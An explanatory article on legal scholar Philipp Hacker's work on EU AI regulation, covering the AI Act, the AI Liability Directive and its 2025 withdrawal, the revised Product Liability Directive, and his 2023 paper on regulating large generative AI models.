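# Philipp Hacker on regulating generative AI and the EU's liability rules

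## Who Philipp Hacker is and the European laws he writes about

Philipp Hacker is a legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence in the European Union. He has headed the Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, since September 2020, according to the European New School of Digital Studies' *Curriculum Vitae* (2026). His fields also include contract law, data protection and intellectual property, according to the School's page *Chair for Law and Ethics of the Digital Society*. He often works with computer scientists on explainable AI, algorithmic fairness and the climate effects of AI, and publishes in law journals and at computer science conferences. He testified at a hearing on generative AI before the German parliament's digital affairs committee, transcribed in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der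 38. Sitzung* (2023), and speaks to journalists at press briefings such as Science Media Center Germany's *AI Act* (2023). He also advises some of the institutions whose laws he criticises. For the European Parliament, he wrote a study of AI liability, Hacker (2024), *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, and co-chaired a working group on the same subject in 2024 and 2025. He sits on the AI Act Advisory Forum, which advises the EU's AI Office and national authorities on applying the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

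The AI Act sets duties for the companies that build and use AI, and public authorities enforce them. Liability law decides whether a person harmed by an AI system gets compensation, and who pays it. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, stresses how much the two depended on each other, because the draft AI Act gave affected people no rights of their own and the liability proposals contained no concrete rules on how to develop or run an AI system.

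### The AI Act

The European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act's duties grow with the risk of the use, and the Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The second covers high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the systems meet strict requirements. The third covers limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers everything else, which is most AI software. This software carries minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves it largely unregulated.

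A system, such as the software in a surgical robot, can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or assessing whether someone should get a loan. Before such a system goes on the market, its maker has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

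Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, meaning whoever develops a system or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. A *deployer* is a professional user. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a supermarket chain, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use. A person who uses AI privately at home is not a deployer at all. (The drafts of 2021 and 2022 still said "user" where the final Act says "deployer".)

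The first draft hardly dealt with general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks. It sorted systems by their intended purpose, which works well enough for a program that only scores loan applications. But the model behind a chatbot can both write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, and its developer cannot know in advance how a customer will use it. The draft also came nineteen months before ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. By then the Council, which represents the member states' governments, was about to adopt a position with provisions on general-purpose AI. The European Parliament followed in June 2023 with specific rules for "foundation models", another name for GPAI models. The final Act has a separate chapter that regulates these models by their capabilities.

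The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The timetable below comes from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter on general-purpose models, governance rules and most penalties |
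| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement begins for the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for testing AI |
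| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), set the last two dates. Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The amendment postponed these dates by sixteen and twelve months respectively. The European Parliament briefing dates the law's adoption by Council and Parliament to 29 May 2026, though *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) places the Parliament's vote in June.

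One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. These matter in practice because a company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that its system complies with the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo thinks the real problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus avoided it. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". For the supermarket chain and its software supplier, the high-risk rules still won't apply to their CV-sorting tool for another year.

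### What an injured person has to prove

None of this compensates an injured person. For that they need a claim for damages, and European legal systems offer several kinds. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied one of the liability proposals, gives the example of a traffic accident. The victim may have claims against the driver for careless driving, against the car's owner simply because the car was involved, and against the manufacturer because the brakes were defective.

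The claim against the driver is an example of *fault-based liability*. The victim normally has to prove damage, a fault (the breach of a duty of care), and a causal link between the two. Fault-based liability is the default in European law. It can apply to any activity and any wrongdoer, and depending on national law it can cover lost profits or discrimination as well as physical injury.

The claim against the owner rests on *strict liability*, which makes someone pay whether or not they were careless. The victim only has to show that the risk materialised, for instance that the car was involved in the accident. The usual justification is that whoever benefits from exposing the public to a risk should pay for the harm it causes. National laws reserve strict liability for particular dangers, typically motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants, but the dangers covered vary a good deal between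 countries.

The claim against the manufacturer comes from EU law. Since 1985 the Product Liability Directive (PLD) has let people claim compensation from the producer of a defective product for injuries and damage to their private property. The victim has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. Lawyers therefore usually class it as strict liability, although having to prove a defect makes the claim harder to establish than the one against the car's owner.

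AI can make several of these elements hard to prove. Suppose a delivery robot swerves and knocks over a pedestrian, breaking her wrist. She can prove the damage with an X-ray. To prove fault, she would have to show that the developer did something a careful developer would not have done, such as training the robot on too few images of crowded pavements. But the company holds the training data and test results and has little reason to share them. Hacker calls this institutional opacity. He distinguishes it from technical opacity, which remains even with full access because experts find it hard to interpret how a deep learning system works.

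Causation is even harder to prove. Even if the pedestrian could show that the training data were poor, they would still have to show that the poor data caused this particular swerve. An expert may be able to find the rule in a conventional program that sent the robot the wrong way, but a trained model has no such rule. Some systems also keep learning after they go on sale, so the version an expert examines may not be the one that caused the accident. And if even the developers could not foresee what the system would do, they can argue that they were not careless.

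In 2022 this was mostly a prediction. The European Commission acknowledged that the problem had not yet arisen in any court case, because most AI systems with these characteristics had not reached the market. It also accepted that simple rule-based software causes no special difficulty. The Commission wanted people harmed by AI to be no worse off than people harmed by older technology. It also wanted to reassure businesses. In a 2020 survey, 43% of EU companies named liability as an obstacle to adopting AI, more than named any other external obstacle.

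### The two liability proposals of September 2022

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for high-risk AI and, for all other AI, a rule that defendants must disprove fault. The Commission considered strict liability, possibly with compulsory insurance, for AI uses with a particular risk profile. It decided to make claims easier to prove first and review the case for strict liability later. On 28 September 2022, it proposed a new AI Liability Directive (AILD) and a revision of the Product Liability Directive (PLD). The revised PLD became law in 2024, while the Commission later withdrew the AILD, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* notes.

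Both were directives, whereas the AI Act is a regulation. An EU *regulation* applies directly in every member state, in the same words. A *directive* sets a result that the member states must achieve, and each national parliament writes its own law to achieve it. This leaves room for national traditions, but the resulting laws can differ. Differences between national data protection laws under an earlier directive were a key reason why the EU replaced that directive with a regulation, the GDPR.

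Under the AILD, claims for compensation would still have come from national law. The directive would only have changed how people prove those claims when AI is involved, using two main tools.

The first was disclosure of evidence, which was available only for high-risk systems. A job applicant might suspect, for example, that a CV-sorting tool rejected her because of her sex. She would first ask the provider or the employer for the relevant evidence about the system. If they refused, a court could order disclosure if she presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and take trade secrets into account. If the defendant ignored the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

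The second tool was a presumption of causation, which covered only the link between the defendant's fault and what the AI system did. Our applicant would first need to establish fault, either with evidence or through the presumption just described. For the provider of a high-risk system, fault meant breaching certain AI Act duties, such as the rules on training data. It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output. She still had to prove that the output led to her loss, for instance that the employer turned her down because of the low ranking. The court would then presume that the bad training data had caused the low ranking.

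This second presumption covered all AI systems, but under different conditions. For systems that were not high-risk, it applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, it did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation. It applied against private users only in narrow circumstances, such as when they had materially interfered with the system's operation. Both presumptions were *rebuttable*, meaning the defendant could defeat them with contrary evidence.

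The PLD revision was broader, covering products of every kind. It settled a long-running dispute by stating that software is a product, so an AI developer could be liable as a manufacturer even if it sold no hardware. Importers and, under certain conditions, online platforms could be liable too. People could also be compensated for lost data.

The revision also had its own rules on evidence, which covered both AI and non-AI products. Courts could order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claim looked plausible. They would presume a defect if the defendant did not comply, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If a product's technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the claimant might only have to show that the product had contributed to the damage and was likely to be defective.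 The defendant could rebut these presumptions too.

Hacker's 2023 paper sets the two proposals side by side. The main differences are these:

| | PLD revision | AILD |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | EU law | National law |
| What it harmonises | The conditions of liability and the rules of proof | The rules of proof only |
| Scope | Physical products and software, including AI | AI systems only |
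| Type of liability | Strict ("supposedly" strict, in Hacker's words) | Fault-based |
| Possible defendants | Manufacturers and others in the supply chain | Manufacturers, professional users and consumers |
| Damage covered | Death, personal injury, property damage, loss of data | Potentially also violations of fundamental rights and purely financial loss |
| Degree of harmonisation | Full | Minimum |

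A victim could use either route or both, and the choice would often depend on the kind of damage. The pedestrian with the broken wrist could sue the robot's manufacturer under the PLD and also bring a fault-based claim against the company operating it, with help from the AILD. The rejected job applicant would get nothing from the PLD, because lost earnings from a job she never got are neither an injury nor damage to property. She would have to rely on national law, which may or may not compensate that kind of loss.

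The last row of the table shows how much freedom member states would keep. Full harmonisation means that they may not depart from the EU rules in either direction, even to help victims. Minimum harmonisation lets them protect victims more than the EU rules require, but not less. Under the AILD, for example, a member state could have made defendants disprove their fault in every AI case, as Germany already does for drivers in road accidents. It could also have kept or introduced strict liability for AI, as long as it did not depend on a product defect.

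## His critique of the liability directives and what became law, 2022 to 2026

Hacker circulated the first version of his paper on the two liability proposals in November 2022, two months after the Commission published them, and revised it in July 2023. He thought both drafts improved on existing law but that many people harmed by AI would still lose in court, partly because the Commission had split the subject into one directive for fault and another for supposedly strict liability.

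### Why he calls the split a fiction

Product liability lawyers distinguish between manufacturing, instruction and design defects. If an interrupted download leaves one car with half an AI model, that car has a manufacturing defect. If the manual omits a necessary warning, the product has an instruction defect. But developers usually train a model once and install it in every device, so a system that confuses lorries with bridges does so in every car that runs it. Hacker expects most AI cases to involve design defects like this one.

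To prove a design defect, the victim generally must show that the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a better design. Hacker argues that this amounts to proving a breach of a duty of care, as in a fault-based claim. He therefore calls it a fiction that the PLD imposes truly strict liability.

If he is right, victims need the same help with proof under both directives, but the drafts differed. For example, an obvious malfunction triggered a presumption of defect under the PLD but no presumption of fault under the AILD. The AILD, however, let victims ask for evidence before suing, while the PLD seemed to require them to file a claim first, which in many countries means paying court fees. Hacker saw no good reason for these differences. He wanted a single regulation to replace both directives, but conceded that governments attached to their national liability law were unlikely to accept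 one. Much of his paper is therefore about repairing the drafts.

### The people the drafts left out

The AILD took its list of high-risk systems from the AI Act. Hacker objects that the AI Act deals with risk to society as a whole, whereas liability law has to deal with individuals. Suppose an AI application will seriously harm five people in a country of one million. A regulator might reasonably decide that it is not high-risk, but those five people still need a way to claim compensation. In the drafts of the time, relying on this list disadvantaged victims of self-driving cars, which were exempt from the AI Act's core duties, and victims of insurance pricing outside life and health insurance. The Council's draft also left out emotion recognition.

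A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law) narrowed the AILD further by excluding cases in which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The Commission reasoned that causation was no harder to prove in these cases than in cases without AI. But the AI Act required human oversight of high-risk systems, so a company that complied with it might have left its customers without the AILD's help. Hacker also disputes the Commission's reasoning, because a claimant would have to show that the human reviewer should have overruled a complex system, which is harder than proving ordinary carelessness.

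The drafts' plausibility test for disclosure could also block victims of discrimination, who often fail a similar test under EU equality law. Hacker would ask only for evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement, but would keep the plausibility test for competitors, who might sue to get at trade secrets. Even claimants whose requests succeeded could receive a large volume of technical records and have to pay an expert to read them, since defendants have an incentive to hand over as much inconclusive data as possible.

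### When an AI system is defective

Even with full access to the data, a court needs a way to tell a defective AI system from one that is merely imperfect. The PLD draft relied on the safety that the public is entitled to expect, a standard Hacker finds vague. He discusses a fatal crash in May 2016, in which Tesla's Autopilot mistook a lorry crossing the road for a distant bridge and drove into it. Some lawyers would call such a system defective because an average human driver would not have made that mistake.

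Hacker rejects this approach. If the same system causes 90% fewer accidents than human drivers, and removing its last strange error would be very expensive, holding the manufacturer liable for that error could keep a much safer product off the road. He would judge the system as a whole, for instance by counting accidents per kilometre across all cars that run the same model. He would let technical standards settle the matter where they exist, and otherwise compare the system with people.

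If an AI system performs worse than people on average, the court should presume a defect. The manufacturer can rebut this by showing that people are still safer with the system than without it, for example because it detects cancer in places with no doctors. The manufacturer also has to show that no reasonable alternative design was available. An alternative is reasonable, roughly, if it works equally well and costs less than the damage it would prevent. The manufacturer must also warn users about the errors that remain. A hospital could not defend a mediocre diagnostic system by citing a staff shortage if it could realistically hire people who would help patients more.

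If the system performs better than people, the court makes no presumption, but the manufacturer must still adopt reasonable alternative designs and give warnings. The product must also have some social value, which rules out AI built to deceive. Without these conditions, liability law would give developers no reason to improve a car once it drives better than the average person. Hacker does not treat every product that falls short of the market leader as defective, because that could leave the leader as the only seller.

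### The bank robbery

Hacker tests the drafts on an invented case. A woman robs a bank, and a camera films her face. The bank's facial recognition software matches the footage to a customer, Ms Smith, and the match automatically freezes her accounts. She misses payments, runs up penalties on her credit line and loses her home. A few weeks later, the match turns out to be wrong. Only 25% of the software's training images showed women, and both the bank and the developer, SmartView, knew this.

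Under the AILD, Ms Smith would first ask SmartView for its training records. If SmartView refused, she could seek a court order, and if it ignored the order, the court would presume that SmartView had breached its duty of care. If it complied, she would have to pay an expert to find the imbalance and show that it broke the AI Act's rule on representative training data. The court would also have to consider it reasonably likely that the imbalance had influenced the match. She would then have to prove that the match caused her losses, which would be fairly easy because the freeze was automatic. The court would only then presume that the imbalance had caused the wrong match. SmartView might reply that even a well-trained system sometimes misidentifies people. Hacker wanted the law to reject this defence explicitly, because it is true of almost every machine learning system and would make the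 presumption useless.

A drafting mistake in the AILD weakens Ms Smith's claim against the bank. Nobody at the bank checked the match, and if SmartView's instructions required a check, the bank breached its duties under the AI Act. But the AILD's presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the system's output. A human check comes after the output, so the bank can argue that the software would have produced the same match anyway. Hacker proposed adding the presumption she needs, that a reviewer would have caught the error and prevented the damage.

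The PLD gives her no claim against the bank, but it looks more promising against SmartView. The court would presume a defect if SmartView withheld evidence. It might also presume one because naming the wrong person is an obvious malfunction, like a glass bottle exploding. It would then presume causation, because eviction and late fees are the kind of damage to expect when a bank wrongly treats a customer as a robber. If these arguments failed, she could argue that the technology made proof excessively difficult and show that a defect and a causal link were likely.

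Hacker's conclusion that Ms Smith has several good routes to compensation seems too optimistic. The PLD draft did not cover purely financial losses such as penalties and eviction costs, a gap he criticises elsewhere in the paper. She could therefore prove the defect and the causal link and still recover little.

Other victims would struggle even to prove a malfunction. Nobody can look up Ms Smith's "true" credit score to compare it with the one the software produced, whereas anyone can check whether she is the woman in the footage.

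### Strict liability for cars, presumptions for credit scores

Hacker's alternative distinguishes AI systems by whether they harm people when they work properly. He calls a self-driving car an illegitimate-harm model because society does not want it to harm anyone, and a car that works properly does not run people over. A credit-scoring system is a legitimate-harm model because it turns some people down even when it works properly.

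If the car hits a cyclist, he would make its manufacturer or professional user pay without any inquiry into what went wrong. They could still plead *force majeure* (an event outside anyone's control) or the cyclist's own carelessness. This avoids a long technical dispute. It also affects how many such cars a company puts on the road, because the company pays for all the accidents they cause, including those that more care would not have prevented.

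If the same rule applied to credit scoring, a lender would owe damages to an applicant who could never have repaid the loan. Hacker would therefore have the court presume that the system was faulty and that the fault caused the loss, but let the lender disprove this with information about the training data and the system's fairness. The draft AI Act already required providers to document much of this information.

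| System or defendant | Liability Hacker proposes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI that should harm nobody | Strict; the victim proves only damage and causation | Self-driving car, medical AI |
| Prohibited AI | Strict, for developers and all users | A system built for a banned practice |
| High-risk AI that has to disadvantage some people | Rebuttable presumptions of fault or defect, and of causation | Credit scoring, recruitment |
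| AI that is not high-risk, and small or medium-sized firms | The same rebuttable presumptions | A start-up in its product's first three years on the market |
| Consumers using AI | Ordinary fault, with a limited presumption of causation | Someone who runs a robot mower over gravel and injures a passer-by |

As a rough dividing line, Hacker suggests that a use belongs in the legitimate-harm group if, say, more than 20% of its outputs would cause damage even with perfect predictions. (The paper has "illegitimate" here, evidently a slip.) The classification depends more on the use than on the technology. Hacker counts some facial recognition as legitimate-harm, for example where it leads to a justified arrest. Ms Smith's case would probably fall in this group too, because the bank wants to freeze a real robber's account. She would then get presumptions rather than strict liability.

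He would apply strict liability to a general-purpose model only where someone used it for a specific high-risk purpose in the illegitimate-harm category. The model's developer and the company using it would then be jointly liable to the victim.

In return, developers would get safe harbours, meaning thresholds that let them presume they have met a legal duty. For a recruitment tool, the AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" could mean an accuracy above 80% and an F1 score above 0.8. The F1 score combines the share of recommended candidates who are suitable with the share of suitable candidates who are recommended. Accuracy alone can mislead. If 2 out of 100 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 98% accurate but has an F1 score of zero. Hacker also wanted "red zones", in which a court would presume that the developer had broken the rules.

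In the same paper, Hacker proposes a "sustainable design defect", which would arise if a developer passed over a comparably good model with a smaller carbon footprint. He does not explain who could claim compensation for it.

Some people fear that strict liability will stifle innovation or become impossible to insure. In response, Hacker proposes capping damages, subsidising insurance for small firms and giving those firms the lighter regime in the table. Gerhard Wagner, a German liability scholar, opposed extending product liability to purely financial losses because such claims could multiply without limit. Hacker takes this concern seriously and would apply strict liability to purely financial losses only for prohibited systems and for high-risk illegitimate-harm systems that mainly cause financial damage. By his own account, none of the major high-risk uses in the economy meets that description.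 This answers Wagner's objection, but it also means that strict liability for purely financial losses would rarely apply.

### The 2024 study and its opponents

Hacker returned to the subject in a September 2024 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. The AI Act had become law by then, and member states were asking whether they still needed the AILD. Hacker criticised the Commission for examining too few policy options and cutting its cost-benefit analysis short, especially on strict liability. This gap mattered because the Commission had deferred strict liability to a later review.

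He recommended a mix of fault-based and strict liability, and wanted the AILD to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact AI systems" and software. The law firm Noerr gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of the models that the directive would explicitly include. Including such models was a change of emphasis, since in 2023 he had worried that strict rules would burden their developers. The two positions can be consistent, because bringing a model under rules on evidence is a smaller step than making its developer strictly liable. He also recommended turning the directive into a software liability regulation, to keep national rules from diverging. This extends his 2023 argument that complex software should follow the same rules as AI if it is just as opaque and unpredictable.

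The main objection was that the revised PLD already covered software and made the AILD superfluous. According to LexBlog, member states kept resisting after the study appeared, arguing that the AILD could create needless complexity and legal uncertainty. The Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. But Hacker had noted in his study that the PLD does not cover all the kinds of damage that AI can cause. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, also saw overlaps but thought the PLD left enough "loopholes" to justify going ahead, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The objection holds for a pedestrian with a broken wrist, who can use the PLD, but not for someone who loses a job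 opportunity to a biased ranking.

Others wanted more strict liability than Hacker did. Bertolini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, another study for the Parliament, proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible towards the victim. He shares much of Hacker's diagnosis. CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules* reports that he found that even the revised PLD keeps a fault-based structure, and that the AILD would have had limited effect. With a single responsible operator, a victim would not have to work out which company along the supply chain to sue. But according to Inside Privacy, Bertolini uses the AI Act's definition of high-risk, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. Unless the regime limited the damage it covered, lenders would have to compensate people for correctly refusing them credit, which is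 the problem Hacker raised.

### The withdrawal of the AILD

When Bertolini's study appeared in July 2025, the Commission had already announced that it planned to withdraw the AILD. The announcement came in its work programme of 11 February 2025, which cited "no foreseeable agreement". It followed the AI Action Summit in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American pressure may have influenced the decision but notes that the proposal was already in trouble. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped*, described the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify rules for businesses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, had pushed hard for the withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the file, was not fully committed to defending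 the directive.

Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). Hacker had made the same criticism in 2023, but he proposed a regulation as the remedy. Withdrawing the directive leaves fault-based claims under national laws, which already differ. One leading EU lawmaker said the decision would "only benefit Big Tech" (Coulter, *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit*, 2025).

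Some lawmakers and member states tried and failed to save the proposal, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*. The Commission approved the withdrawal at a meeting on 16 July 2025, and the notice appeared in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

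### The Product Liability Directive as adopted

That left the PLD, which the EU had adopted in October 2024. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Richtlinie über die Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (2024), kept the main features Hacker had welcomed, including coverage of software and presumptions of defect and causation. It included few of the changes he had requested.

| What Hacker asked for | The adopted PLD |
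|---|---|
| A binding exemption for non-commercial open-source software | Yes; the exemption moved from a recital into the articles |
| Evidence that a claimant's lawyer can understand | Largely; courts can require parties to present it in an accessible and understandable way |
| Disclosure before the victim files a claim | No; left to national law |
| No plausibility test for ordinary claimants | No; the test remains |
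| Compensation for purely financial loss from high-risk AI | No |
| Compensation for commercially used property | No, if the owner uses it exclusively for professional purposes |
| An EU fund for victims of defects that nobody could have discovered | No; member states may set up their own compensation schemes |

The refusal to cover financial loss matters most. Without the AILD, Ms Smith and the rejected job applicant have to rely largely on national law, and they do not get the help with proof that the directive would have given them. If the applicant can present facts that suggest discrimination, EU equality law still makes the employer disprove it, though Hacker points out that many claimants cannot do this. The GDPR also entitles people to damages for breaches of data protection law, unless the company proves it was not responsible.

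Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the PLD into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected that date by one day in May 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026). Products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules.

On 17 December 2025, the German cabinet adopted a bill that the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability law since 1989. According to A&O Shearman's *Germany*, the Bundestag held its first reading on 4 March 2026, and the law was planned to take effect on 9 December. The bill was still before parliament in June, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

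## The 2023 paper "Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models"

Hacker began writing about ChatGPT soon after he first circulated his critique of the liability proposals. In January 2023, he, Andreas Engel and Theresa List published *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* on Verfassungsblog. Hacker developed the argument into a paper with Engel, a researcher at Heidelberg University, and Marco Mauer, a student assistant at Hacker's institute. After several drafts, they published the final version, *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, in June 2023 at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

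"Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models" uses the term "large generative AI models" (LGAIMs) for systems such as ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its main question is which duties belong to the company that builds such a model and which to the companies that put it to a risky use. In early 2023, the paper argued that the law should mostly regulate uses. By June, it also called for minimum standards for every model.

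### The Council's draft

The paper criticizes Articles 4a to 4c of the AI Act, in the version that the Council agreed on 6 December 2022. France had proposed the first rules on general-purpose AI in May 2022, while it chaired the Council, and few non-specialists noticed. Under Article 4b, the provider of a general-purpose system had to meet the high-risk requirements if anyone might use it for a high-risk purpose. Article 4c let providers avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. The Parliament had not yet settled its position, but Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, mention reports that it would add to the high-risk list AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing.

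Hacker and his co-authors thought the Council's definition covered too much. It described general-purpose systems as performing "generally applicable functions" and gave image recognition as an example, so software that can only tell people from dogs in photographs might qualify. In his written evidence to the Bundestag that May, *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, Hacker (2023) called the term "inherently vague" and preferred "foundation model", which computer scientists already used.

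They also objected to the amount of risk management required by Article 9 of the draft, under which providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The maker of a CV-sorting tool can do this for its one use, but OpenAI would have had to do it for every high-risk use in the Act's annexes, and test ChatGPT's performance and cybersecurity for each. Many of these uses would never make commercial sense, and the right safeguards often depend on details that nobody knows until a customer builds something. Compliance would be harder for developers of models that can do more. Under the liability proposals, a developer that did not comply would also have been easier to sue.

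Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could perhaps afford all this, but the draft also covered open-source developers, including some with no commercial aim. Stable Diffusion, for instance, came out of a research project at LMU Munich, and the Act's research exemption would probably have stopped applying once the model became public. Hacker and his co-authors feared that only the largest companies would stay in the market, and pointed to similar effects of the GDPR. The Verfassungsblog post adds that if developers kept their best models out of the EU, European companies might build on weaker and less thoroughly tested ones.

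These objections depend on a strict reading of the draft. The Commission was going to decide later how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems, so nobody yet knew how heavy the duties would be. Hacker and his co-authors also thought that the Article 4c exception would usually fail, because a developer could hardly claim in good faith that it expected no high-risk use. Helberger and Diakopoulos feared instead that providers could opt out so easily that they would have almost no incentive to make their models safe.

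### Birthday invitations and job applications

"Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models" interprets the Council's draft as requiring OpenAI, for example, to manage the risks of using ChatGPT to grade job applications, even if every customer only wanted it to write birthday invitations. The paper proposes instead that the high-risk duties apply when someone turns the model into a grading tool, and that they fall on the companies that do so. It compares this with product safety law, under which a screw has to meet aerospace standards if it goes into a spaceship but not if a DIY shop sells it for general use.

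In *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*, their summary for the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Hacker, Engel and Mauer distinguish developers, deployers, two kinds of user, and recipients to divide up the duties. They use "deployer" for the firm that fine-tunes a model for a particular use, whereas in the final AI Act the term means a professional user.

| Role | Example | Main duties under the proposal |
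|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, which trains the underlying model | Reporting on the model, checking its training data for bias, moderating content, helping deployers and users to comply |
| Deployer | A software firm that fine-tunes the model to grade applications | High-risk duties for that use, reporting, moderating content |
| Professional user | The employer that grades applications with the tool | High-risk duties for that use, labelling AI-generated content that it publishes |
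| Non-professional user | The parent who writes the invitation | No duty to disclose the use of AI |
| Recipient | A family that gets the invitation, or a consumer who sees an AI-generated advertisement | None |

The comparison with screws has a weakness. An aircraft maker can test a screw before using it, but the software firm in the table can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so it needs OpenAI's help to comply with the Act.

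### Making companies cooperate

The Council's draft already required providers to cooperate with users and give them the necessary information. The authors found this too vague. They would require a developer that has authorised a use to help the companies involved comply with the AI Act.

Developers will often reply that the information is a trade secret. This concern may be valid, because a customer can also be a competitor. American courts deal with the same problem during pretrial discovery, when the parties to a lawsuit demand documents from each other. A judge can issue a protective order that keeps a document confidential, limits who may see it or exempts a trade secret altogether. The judge can also appoint a *special master*, an independent person who helps manage the process, for example by reviewing disputed documents. Hacker and his co-authors wanted European courts to have similar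 powers, with penalties for anyone who breaks a protective order. Companies could add their own non-disclosure agreements and non-compete clauses.

"Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models" borrows its approach to liability from Article 26 of the GDPR, which applies when two organisations jointly decide why and how to process personal data. They can divide the work, but a victim can claim full compensation from either. If the grading tool discriminated against women, a rejected applicant could sue either OpenAI or the software firm, and whichever company paid could recover a share from the other. If OpenAI kept control by running the model on its own servers, it would often bear most of the cost in the end. The companies would have to disclose the main terms of their agreement so that the applicant knew whom to ask for evidence.

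Under the paper's proposal, however, a company's liability would also end where its influence over the model ends. OpenAI could then argue that the discrimination came from the fine-tuning, and the software firm could blame the original model. Joint liability should spare the applicant this kind of dispute. The disclosed agreement might help her, but the companies would write it themselves. Helberger and Diakopoulos warn that contracts between providers and users can reflect unequal bargaining power, and they want regulators to check whether the terms are fair.

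### Duties that do not depend on the use

Some of the proposed duties would apply even if nobody used the model for anything risky. Developers and deployers would have to report where the training data came from and how they selected it, how well the model performs, and what they have done about harmful content. Where technically feasible, they should also publish the model's greenhouse gas emissions.

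Professional users would have to disclose which parts of their published content came from a model. If Adidas designed a product with Stable Diffusion, for example, it would have to tell its customers. Hacker and his co-authors concede that disclosure matters less for such products than for journalism, research or teaching, where it may prompt readers to check the facts. They are open to exempting some commercial uses later.

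A parent who uses AI to write an invitation would not have to disclose it, and neither would someone who posts AI-generated propaganda from a private account. Hacker and his co-authors accept this gap for now because people who post harmful content would probably ignore the rule. They would reconsider if tools for detecting AI-generated content became reliable enough. They also call for watermarks that are easy to recognise but hard for an average user to remove.

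On risk management, the January blog post suggested that developers could release powerful models in stages to allow time to examine them thoroughly. The full high-risk rules would still apply only to high-risk uses. But staged release restricts the model itself, so even the first version of the argument covered models as well as applications.

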